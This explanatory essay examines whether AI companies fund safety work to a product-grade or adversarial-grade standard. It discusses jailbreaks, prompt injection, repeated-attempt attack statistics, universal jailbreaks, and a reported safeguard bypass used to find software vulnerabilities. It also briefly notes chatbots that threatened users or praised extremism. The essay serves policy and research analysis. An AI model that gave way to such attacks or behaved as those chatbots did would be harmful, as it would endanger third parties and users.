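# Product-grade and adversarial-grade standards in commercially funded AI safety work

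## Two standards of safety and why the difference matters for funding

Companies that sell AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pay for a lot of safety work. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, to make fewer false statements and to finish tasks without mistakes. Much of this also improves the product, so companies have a commercial reason to fund it. People disagree about how far the companies take this work, and about whether governments and philanthropists should pay for safety work beyond that point.

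ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a fair example. Most people who use it want help with an email or some code, get something usable and come back the next day. In spring 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set out to get hacking tips from the newest version and succeeded in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This kind of work is called red-teaming, which means paid or invited attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to measure and improve them. The team found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained or set it to refuse.

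The same chatbot can pass one safety standard and fail another. The product-grade standard is the level of safety that satisfies ordinary customers, using a product as intended, well enough that they keep paying. The adversarial-grade standard is the level that holds against a skilled attacker searching for failures, or the level needed where a single failure could be catastrophic. This standard doesn't require a system to be unbreakable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. In practice, the standard has to specify an attacker, a budget and a harm.

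### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on the requests it normally gets, weighted by how often each one occurs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst. Suppose request x turns up with frequency w(x), and the model fails on it with probability f(x). The average failure rate is the sum of w(x) × f(x) over all requests, while the worst case is the largest value of f(x). An odd input that no ordinary customer would type has a w(x) close to zero, so the model can fail on it every time and the average will hardly change. But attackers look for any single request where f(x) is large, regardless of how often ordinary customers send it.

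Nobody can calculate the true worst case for a language model, because there are too many possible inputs to check, so testers use approximations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, uses one in which the model passes for a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The document also warns that a poor score on many of its tests does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built those tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly.

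Even an average over hostile inputs can mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. (OpenAI also runs safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, so a real attacker would have to get past those as well as the model's own refusals.) The testing firm Artificial Analysis now combines both sorts of test in one score. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index is useful to someone choosing a model, but they can't tell from the combined score alone which part of it improved.

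### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate p is 0.1% per request, an ordinary user who makes ten requests a day sees a failure about once every three months, which many would tolerate. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 5,000 has a 99% chance.

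Suppose the company makes the model ten times better, so that p = 0.01%. The attacker's chances fall to about 10% and 39%. This is real progress, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts has the same chances as before, and software can automate the attempts. The ordinary user goes from one failure every three months to one every two or three years. Few customers seem likely to notice, let alone pay extra.

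The same calculation matters even without an attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information among billions of real requests. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a trial of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it, while a billion requests will produce about a thousand failures. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the bad behaviour, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how much higher the maximum will rise as the number of requests grows. The forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

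### What the independence assumption hides

Real attempts are not independent, and the errors run in both directions.

The value of p varies between requests. If a model never fails on one harmful request and fails 0.2% of the time on another, the average is 0.1%, as before. After 1,000 attempts at each, an attacker has no chance of success on the first and an 86% chance on the second, an average of 43%. Putting the average p into the formula gives 63%. Whenever p differs between requests, this method overestimates the average chance of success over repeated attempts.

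Published measurements of prompt injection fit this. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, like browsing or running code. In a prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. The 15-attempt figures below come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the 200-attempt figure comes from VentureBeat. The formula column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

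| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts, on a benchmark from the testing firm Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 row is for an agent working through a graphical interface. In a restricted coding environment, the same model had no failures in 200 attempts, as VentureBeat also reported.

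Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a better formula in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They let p vary from request to request along a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which the attacker has not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the attack, the model and the test. They often found α below 1, in which case doubling the attempts removes less than half of the remaining share. From 100 attempts per request, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong.

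The formula also understates the attacker's chances in other ways. In an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, p can rise as the attacker learns from earlier attempts. A successful attack may also be reusable. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain; *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of them. An attacker who has found one no longer faces odds of one in a thousand. Finally, someone refused by one company's model will probably try another's.

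But companies also watch for people who keep trying. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so the 900th attempt may face stricter refusals than the first. The 63% and 99% figures show how a safeguard that fails rarely enough to satisfy customers can be close to useless against a patient attacker, but because of this monitoring they are not forecasts.

### Who is harmed when the work falls short

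The dispute covers several kinds of work, and the victims differ.

Reliability is how often a system does a task correctly under normal use. When an AI agent botches an order or breaks a piece of software, the firm that bought it bears most of the loss. Reliability concerns average-case performance, which is harder to measure than it looks. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested models repeatedly on identical safety prompts and treated reliability as one minus the probability of a safety failure. In the first round, about 5.5% of answers failed even at the setting meant to make output least random. Models that looked alike on three or fewer samples per prompt turned out to have quite different failure rates.

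A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It mainly hurts the user who believes it, and sometimes people who depend on that user, such as patients or clients. Users complain about hallucinations, and one of OpenAI's tests consists of conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. These reports give the company both a warning and something to train against.

Prompt injection also harms the paying customer. The attacks in the Gray Swan tests included attempts to steal data, destroy data and make unauthorised payments. The customer has good reason to want protection, but may not find out what happened until much later, or at all.

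Jailbreaks are unusual because the user who succeeds with one gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain. The harm falls on third parties, such as a hospital whose network goes down or, in the worst case, the victims of a chemical or biological attack. Economists call harm to people other than the company and its customers an externality.

The two standards can overlap, because a worst-case failure can also hurt the company's business, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Three days after it released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users for nearly three weeks. Anthropic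 found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same things, but it still trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the classifier also causes more false refusals (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) during routine coding, which makes the product slightly worse for ordinary customers.

### What funding adds

An outside funder is a philanthropist, foundation or government body that pays for safety work and does not sell the model. Such a funder should compare the world with its grant to the world without it, not to the world before it. If a company was already going to spend its own money next year to cut its attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal) from 5% to 1%, a foundation that pays for this work mostly saves the company money. If the grant speeds up the work, its effect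 on safety is that the drop happens sooner, perhaps by three months. But if the company would never have gone below 1% and the grant brings the rate down to 0.01%, the grant is responsible for that entire further drop. The grant's effect therefore depends on where the company would have stopped, which an outsider has to guess.

The question would go away if models became robust just by becoming more capable, but so far this does not seem to be happening. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack in data from a public competition. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes the large gains to companies' deliberate investment in particular areas. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Robustness therefore needs funding, but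 that funding will not make systems perfectly robust.

A lack of money isn't always the problem, either. FAR.AI put the cost of breaking the models it tested at $58 to over $14,000, and it reported that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. If that is right, a grant for new research would do little for the weakest models, whose makers could copy the defences their competitors already use. A funder also can't make a company turn on a safeguard that annoys its customers.

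Some would question whether the further work is worth funding. *Is 99% Enough?*, a blog post by a security researcher, recommends defences that put attacks out of reach of 99% of users, and treats research beyond that mainly as a way of understanding models. It argues that because no defence lasts, work on the last 1% would never end, and that a setting that can't tolerate any failure perhaps shouldn't have a language model in it. This is sensible advice for many products. But 1% of 100 million users is a million people, and those who learn to attack models aren't a random sample of users. How much that matters depends on what a successful attacker can do with the model.

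This leads to three positions on funding. The first is that companies will do this work because it pays: customers, especially large firms, won't buy models they can't trust. The second is that companies stop too early, at roughly the product-grade standard, and that outside funders should pay for the rest. The third is that misuse, in which users deliberately use a model to cause harm, is better handled without highly robust models, such as by limiting who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

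## The view that companies will do this work because it pays

People who hold this view argue that AI companies will fix safety problems when customers will pay for the fix. A bank can't put a chatbot in front of its customers if the chatbot invents interest rates. A company whose model threatens users, or helps someone commit a crime, gets bad press and may lose business. Fixing these problems brings in money, and AI companies already have the staff, models and usage data to do it. A foundation that funds work on jailbreak resistance or hallucinations is therefore paying for what a rich company would do anyway, while research that nobody can sell goes unfunded.

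The argument dates back to at least 2020, when Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas by how neglected they were. Robustness got 5 out of 10 for 2015, 3 for 2020 and a predicted 1 for 2030, because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". Critch reasoned that tech companies can't roll out AI products without it. Critch admits that the scores are subjective. They also mainly concern how systems handle conditions unlike those in training, which every product has to do, and barely cover attackers. But others have made a similar argument about misuse, that serious harm from it could ruin an AI company commercially, so the company has good reason to spend heavily on prevention.

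### Three incentives

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines these incentives to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. It sorts 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, into one category each. Better ways of using human feedback in training made up 39% of the papers, and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) made up 24%. Robustness came third, with 10 papers, or 13%.

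Those counts are now more than two years old, and even then they left out whatever the companies kept to themselves. So Delaney and colleagues also looked at what a company gains from each kind of research. They considered three incentives:

- Reputation: a company known for safety finds it easier to hire people and win customers, and a bad incident can cost it both.
- Regulation: a company may need the research to comply with rules that it faces or expects.
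- Usefulness: some safety techniques improve the product. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, as a safety technique. It also made chatbots much more helpful.

They left the companies' own values out of the analysis. They couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice between research areas, and they thought companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew.

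All three incentives favour robustness work. Microsoft's Bing chatbot embarrassed the company at launch by threatening users under the name Sydney. Regulators of surgical robots or driverless cars may demand evidence that a system works in every plausible situation. And companies can sell a more robust model for higher-stakes uses, which is why Delaney and colleagues wrote that robustness work "will be key to further commercializing AI systems". They suspected that the 13% understated the real effort, since publishing defences may help attackers get past them.

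Hallucinations come under what they call honest AI. They found only three papers in that category but expected companies to do more because the work would be so valuable for their products. They expected companies to keep neglecting three other areas. Safety by design means using new methods to build AI that is safer from the outset, for example with formal proofs. Model organisms of misalignment are simple models that researchers build to show a dangerous trait, such as deception, so they can study it. Multi-agent safety deals with what goes wrong when AI systems interact.

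| Area | Papers out of 80 | What a company gains | What puts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer scandals, evidence for regulators, higher-stakes customers | Sometimes lower peak performance |
| Honest AI | 3 | A more dependable product and new markets | Some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near term | Slow research that may yield less capable systems |
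| Model organisms | 1 | Little that improves the product | Public alarm, new regulation, and liability for known dangers |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that work together well | Unclear blame when several companies' systems fail together |

### What later counts add

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted company publications relevant to extreme risks up to the end of May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai. The count left out papers on hallucinations and did not count robustness separately. But the index also lists a safety team at Z.ai, with at least ten technical staff, whose work includes jailbreak prevention and safeguard classifiers. So a company with no papers in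 the count still pays people to stop jailbreaks, as we would expect if this view is right.

Researchers outside the companies also study robustness. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences since 2019. Of the 2,328 on AI safety, 298 were about robustness to attack and 286 about red-teaming, compared with 45 on multi-agent safety and 5 on model organisms. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51, so most came from elsewhere. A funder looking for a neglected area would not choose robustness. Conference papers are a poor measure of work on model organisms, though, because much safety research appears only in blog posts.

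*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best count of papers on hallucinations. It covers generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had 24 papers on hallucinations and factual or coding errors, and the universities had 28. On misinformation, the companies had 8 and the universities had 53. The companies wrote about 30% of all the papers in the sample but 46% of those on hallucinations and errors, so they seem drawn to the problem their customers complain about.

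Strauss and colleagues read their own data as a warning. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment, including hallucinations, and they argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise findings that might put customers off. Both readings could be right, because a company can want fewer hallucinations and still prefer that nobody knows how many remain.

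Publication counts are a weak measure of effort. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies rely on every day. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, estimated from titles that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen while OpenAI's had risen. Readers objected that the labs publish little of their work on leading models, and that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The blog posts they listed include work on model organisms, an area that companies supposedly had no reason to work on. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, because Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach. Still, a company sometimes pays for research without an obvious commercial return, and an analysis based only on incentives will miss that.

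### Paying for what companies need anyway

Some people in AI safety use the commercial argument to criticize how their own field spends its money. Suppose a researcher is worried about superintelligent AI. Because it doesn't exist yet, the researcher tests today's models for deception, red-teams them and builds monitors for them. Each step seems reasonable, but the result is much the same as what a company's own safety team does before a release. The researcher is now working on how to make a product safe enough to ship rather than how to control a superintelligence. The critics think this work is useful but not neglected, and they point out that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has already got AI companies to pay for such work.

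They compare it to self-driving cars. If philanthropists feared that cars might one day go rogue and paid many research teams to make the current ones safer, more people would buy the cars, and the carmakers would have more money to build the next generation. This should trouble a donor who fears the next generation.

The criticism works well against grants for routine testing of current products. It works less well when applied to all red-teaming, since a company may happily pay for a week of it and have no interest in funding the following six months. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) divide the work differently. They agree that alignment work (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) has commercial as well as safety value, and recommend that governments and other public-interest funders specifically support the part that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. So someone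 can accept that a lot of safety work is commercial and still think work on misuse should be funded.

### Problems that company leaders can see

Since late 2025, people in AI safety have debated a more radical argument, that some of this work may even do harm. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them. Leaders are unlikely to release a model, or allow its release, while a legible problem is plainly unsolved. Jailbreaks are probably legible, since anyone can watch one succeed. Other problems are illegible, meaning obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release a model without realising that anything is wrong. If leaders wait for solutions to the legible problems, a researcher who solves one early mainly brings the release forward, which leaves less time to find the illegible ones. Getting leaders to notice an illegible problem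 would be almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait for a solution to that problem too.

This depends on leaders waiting, and the record is mixed. Anthropic didn't put a Mythos-class model on general sale until it had Fable 5, a version with safeguards. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Customers don't always wait either. In July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

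Another objection is that work on legible problems can lead to progress on harder, less visible ones. Researchers may have to learn how to make today's models behave before they can solve the harder problems.

It also isn't clear that all jailbreaks are easy to see. A chief executive who has watched a jailbreak knows that they exist, but the rare failures that Jones and colleagues try to forecast are much harder to see. If so, the argument counts against paying to fix the failures that everyone can see, and possibly in favour of paying to find the rest.

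### Selling safety

If companies need this work, someone can start a business selling it to them. Apart, a research organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, makes this case to would-be founders in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It contrasts the $67 billion a year going into AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and sees four markets: safety in deployment, interpretability and oversight, alignment, and defence against AI-enabled threats. Its examples include Lakera, which sells protection against prompt injection and data loss, and Straumli, which sells audits of AI systems.

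A reader asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring. Apart agreed completely, and said that commercial AI already gives reliability and security a healthy priority. This concession makes the funding gap look smaller and probably helps the commercial view more than the original comparison did.

Apart also warns founders that investors invest for profit, and advises them to take investment late and keep control so that the research doesn't drift. A start-up can't sell more safety than its customers want, either. A firm whose AI agent reads outside email will pay for protection against prompt injection. But the possible victims of a biological attack aren't anyone's customers, so a start-up that wants to protect them needs someone else to pay, perhaps a government or a model developer under government pressure.

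### How far the incentives reach

An incentive to work on a problem doesn't show how far the work will go. The first round of jailbreak fixes may save a company from a scandal, while the tenth may stop only attacks that no customer would ever hear about.

Delaney and colleagues describe a case like this with safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Reputation, regulation and usefulness give companies reasons to run them. But a company also wants its models to pass, so it may make the tests too easy, and outside testers who depend on its business may do the same. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it might be worth governments and philanthropists supporting evaluations regardless of how much companies were spending. The same reasoning seems to apply to red-teaming.

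Their case for robustness also uses the word for both a driverless car that meets an unfamiliar stop sign and a chatbot facing someone who wants help with a weapon. The commercial rewards they list come mostly from handling unfamiliar situations. For example, Sydney embarrassed Microsoft in front of ordinary users, and surgical robots have to deal with unusual patients much more often than hostile ones.

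People who hold the commercial view reply that customers' demands keep rising. Once a company has sold its model to everyone who wants help with email, it has to look for growth in places like hospitals, banks and power grids, where a failure does far more harm. AI agents also raise these demands, because an agent that can spend money or delete files does more damage when it goes wrong. And if the company sells much the same model to everybody, all its customers get the standard that the strictest ones demand.

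This argument is convincing for reliability, hallucinations and prompt injection, where the customer bears much of the loss, but weaker for jailbreaks. A hospital wants the right dose every time, but it gains almost nothing when the model refuses a stranger's request for help with a pathogen, and its own researchers may face more false refusals. The pressure to prevent jailbreaks has to come from reputation and from governments, which have recently applied a good deal of it. After the Fable 5 shutdown, similar restrictions followed for OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that can lose its main product for weeks over one reported bypass has a commercial reason to defend against skilled attackers, at least while it expects governments to keep acting this way.

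## The view that companies stop too early and outside money should cover the rest

A company that fears losing its main product for three weeks will spend money to prevent that. People who hold the second position accept this, but think the company will stop spending too early because it has much less to lose than everyone else does.

### Two arguments from 2023

Aidan O'Gara made a version of this case in December 2023. It has four steps:

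1. Misuse could cause a catastrophe. O'Gara listed cyberattacks and political persuasion as plausible routes, and found biological terrorism the most convincing one.
2. Models didn't reliably refuse to help. In one set of published attacks, GPT-4 misbehaved on 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2 on 2.1%.
3. The problem wouldn't go away by itself. Thousands of papers over a decade had produced few defences that lasted. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had tried to build a text filter that would never let through a description of someone getting hurt. After it published the results, one of its researchers needed about 40 minutes to find a blatant example that the filter missed.
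4. Progress was possible. Researchers had mostly studied unrealistically narrow attacks, so there was room for better tests. Even a defence that stops only some attackers helps, since most attackers have limited skill and money.

O'Gara concluded that companies should do more work on robustness and donors should give it more money, alongside other measures such as legal liability. O'Gara asked for at most 5% or 10% of the research done by people focused on AI safety to go to robustness. This recommendation rested on the assumptions that the most dangerous models would be closed, meaning people could use them only through the developer's servers, and that would-be attackers would have access to them.

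Most of this explains why robustness matters and why it is hard. O'Gara said little about whether companies would pay for it themselves, except that they seemed to tolerate models that people could push into misbehaving. That was fair in 2023 but is a poor guide to what the best-defended companies do now. O'Gara has since become an AI program officer at a grantmaker. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025 and covers much more than robustness, including field-building and advocacy.

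*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a related essay FAR.AI published in March 2023, argues that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average-case performance, even in very capable systems. FAR.AI's researchers had trained a program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training it took less than 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The essay also describes a "robustness tax", meaning that systems often get worse at their normal job when researchers make them harder to fool. One of the best methods for hardening image classifiers got 84% of ordinary images right, a score that unhardened classifiers had reached four years earlier. A company with satisfied customers therefore has little reason to harden its systems.

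The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. It counts robustness as solved if attackers can't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The 45% is based partly on expected spending. In 2023 few people were losing much money to these weaknesses. Once a large part of the world economy runs on vulnerable AI, the essay predicts that robustness will attract perhaps as much money as all of information security, or even as much as a country spends on defence. Companies would therefore pay for the work eventually, but only after the vulnerable systems were already in use.

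FAR.AI didn't conclude from this that donors should step in early, because it considered robustness research crowded and its prospects uncertain. It preferred to develop alignment methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved can be fooled. It was less worried about criminals using chatbots than about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems, because the system in training might learn to exploit its checker.

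Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, spent most of his ten years in the field believing the problem was unsolvable. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage, at least against people who want long, detailed help with something harmful. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood about 1,500 combinations of mostly known attacks, while hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests left out adaptive attacks, so passing them is a minimum standard. Gleave calls what remains "more of an engineering and business problem". When FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as an emergency and another replies that it's "not on our roadmap".

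That is better evidence for the second position than anything in the 2023 essay. If a rich company doesn't use an existing defence, it probably lacks a reason to.

### Where a company stops

In the simplest economic account, a company pays for safety improvements until the next one would cost more than it saves the company. Harm to other people counts only if it hurts the company, through lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

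In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole $500 billion. The company can take a series of safety steps, each of which halves the chance for that year and costs twice as much as the one before.

| Step | Yearly chance afterwards | Cost of the step | Expected saving, company | Expected saving, society |
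|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $5m | $25m | $2,500m |
| 2 | 0.25% | $10m | $12.5m | $1,250m |
| 3 | 0.125% | $20m | $6.3m | $625m |
| 4 | 0.063% | $40m | $3.1m | $313m |
| 5 | 0.031% | $80m | $1.6m | $156m |
| 6 | 0.016% | $160m | $0.8m | $78m |

The company takes two steps and stops, because the third would cost $20 million and save it about $6 million. Five steps would be best for society. The other three cost $140 million and would prevent about $1.1 billion in expected harm, so someone should pay for them. But a funder who pays for the first two only saves the company $15 million.

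Each step saves a quarter as much per dollar spent as the one before. If lawsuits or regulators raised the company's potential loss from $5 billion to $20 billion, the company would take one more step. It would take all five only if its potential loss reached $256 billion, which is more than many companies own.

Companies also have a reason to stop safety work early even when no outsiders are harmed, because a company pays the full cost of a safety discovery that its competitors can then copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave the world with too little exploratory safety research. The paper presents this as a strong suspicion and doesn't measure the shortfall.

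### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the stopping rule a general form. Suppose an attack on a firm's data succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. If the firm spends z on security, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The firm then chooses z to maximise

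[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of spending z is the expected loss it prevents minus z itself. This is highest when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, or −(∂S/∂z) × L = 1, where S is the probability of a loss and L is its size.

Gordon and Loeb assume that data nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends, and that zero spending leaves the probability at v. They also assume that more spending always lowers the probability, with each dollar doing less than the last, and that enough spending brings it as close to zero as the firm likes. They then study two families of functions that fit these assumptions:

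- S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

Here α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both families the best level of spending is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without any extra security, and it is often much lower. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001, v = 1 and L = $400,000, the firm does best by spending $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss, even though an attack will then still succeed half the time.

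The invented example also belongs to the first family, with β = 1 and α = 1 per $5 million. If the company could buy safety in any amount instead of in whole steps, it would spend about $10.8 million, while the best amount for society would be about $153 million.

In the second family, very vulnerable data can be so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With the same α and L as before, this happens when v is above roughly 0.7. A company could reason the same way about a model that skilled attackers nearly always break.

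The 37% figure is easy to misuse as a budget for AI safety. Gordon and Loeb proved it only for certain kinds of function and assumed that new security work has no fixed costs. They also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, because a firm facing ruin would consider more than the average loss and would spend more. L includes only the firm's own losses, so the 37% limit does not account for harm to others.

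In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses the same kind of function to model an AI developer that sells its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot misbehaves. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each firm's investment helps it take business from the others. This counts against the common assumption that competition always makes companies careless. But the developer may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the firms. The firms would be better off if they all paid the developer to invest more in safety, but bargaining over fees doesn't produce that result.

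In the model, when the developer does more safety work, the firms do less, and the total doesn't rise until the firms have stopped completely. A grant could likewise fail to increase the total if it funds work that someone was already going to do. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply mainly to everyday errors, not to the disasters that worry most people who hold the second position.

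### Safety that buyers can't see

The argument so far assumes that customers can tell a robust product from a fragile one. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argues that buyers of security products often can't. It borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers first offer the average value, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad ones are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

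AI models seem to have the same problem. A hospital can check whether a model's answers are right during a month's trial, but it can't easily check whether the model would withstand a month of skilled attacks. So a developer that has paid for that protection will struggle to charge extra for it, and a competitor that has skipped it can offer a lower price.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, firms protect both themselves and their clients, but clients can't observe how much firms spend on security, and firms end up spending too little. The model has two remedies, neither of which requires philanthropic money. A regulator can set a minimum level of security, or the law can move the cost of attacks from clients to firms.

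Anderson also looked at who pays when security fails. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. The banks in those countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks, which used their money more effectively.

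Jailbreaks are a worse case than cars or cash machines. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Chatbot buyers have much the same incentives, even if they can see exactly how well the product resists jailbreaks.

Published tests can therefore solve only part of the problem. They help most with prompt injection, where the buyer is the victim. It also matters who pays the tester. Anderson found that vendors who paid for their own security evaluations had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. This strengthens Delaney and colleagues' case for outside funding of AI evaluations.

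### Would outside money close the gap?

This argument assumes that more money buys more safety, and it may not. Suppose that in the invented example each step after the second reduced the remaining risk by 1% instead of half. The third step would then save society $12.5 million but cost $20 million, so society would stop after the second step, as the company does, even though society has a hundred times as much to lose.

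*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" and calculates that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the calculation compares a risky future with one where the spending has made a good outcome certain. It estimates how much that certainty would be worth, without showing that anyone can provide it.

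If Gleave is right, the further steps may instead be fairly cheap. The company would still stop too early, but closing the gap would cost less. If every step in the example cost only $5 million, the company would take three steps and society would want nine, so the six missing steps would cost $30 million. The case for outside money depends heavily on how costs actually rise, which is an empirical question.

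AI companies may also care about harm to strangers for its own sake, since some were founded by people who worry about catastrophe. In the example, a company that gave other people's losses 12% of the weight of its own would take four of the five steps. It would have to give them slightly more than half the weight of its own to take the fifth, which is the most expensive, so a moderately conscientious company would still stop one step short. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful rivals. And since attackers can switch to a rival's model, even the most careful company can't close the gap alone.

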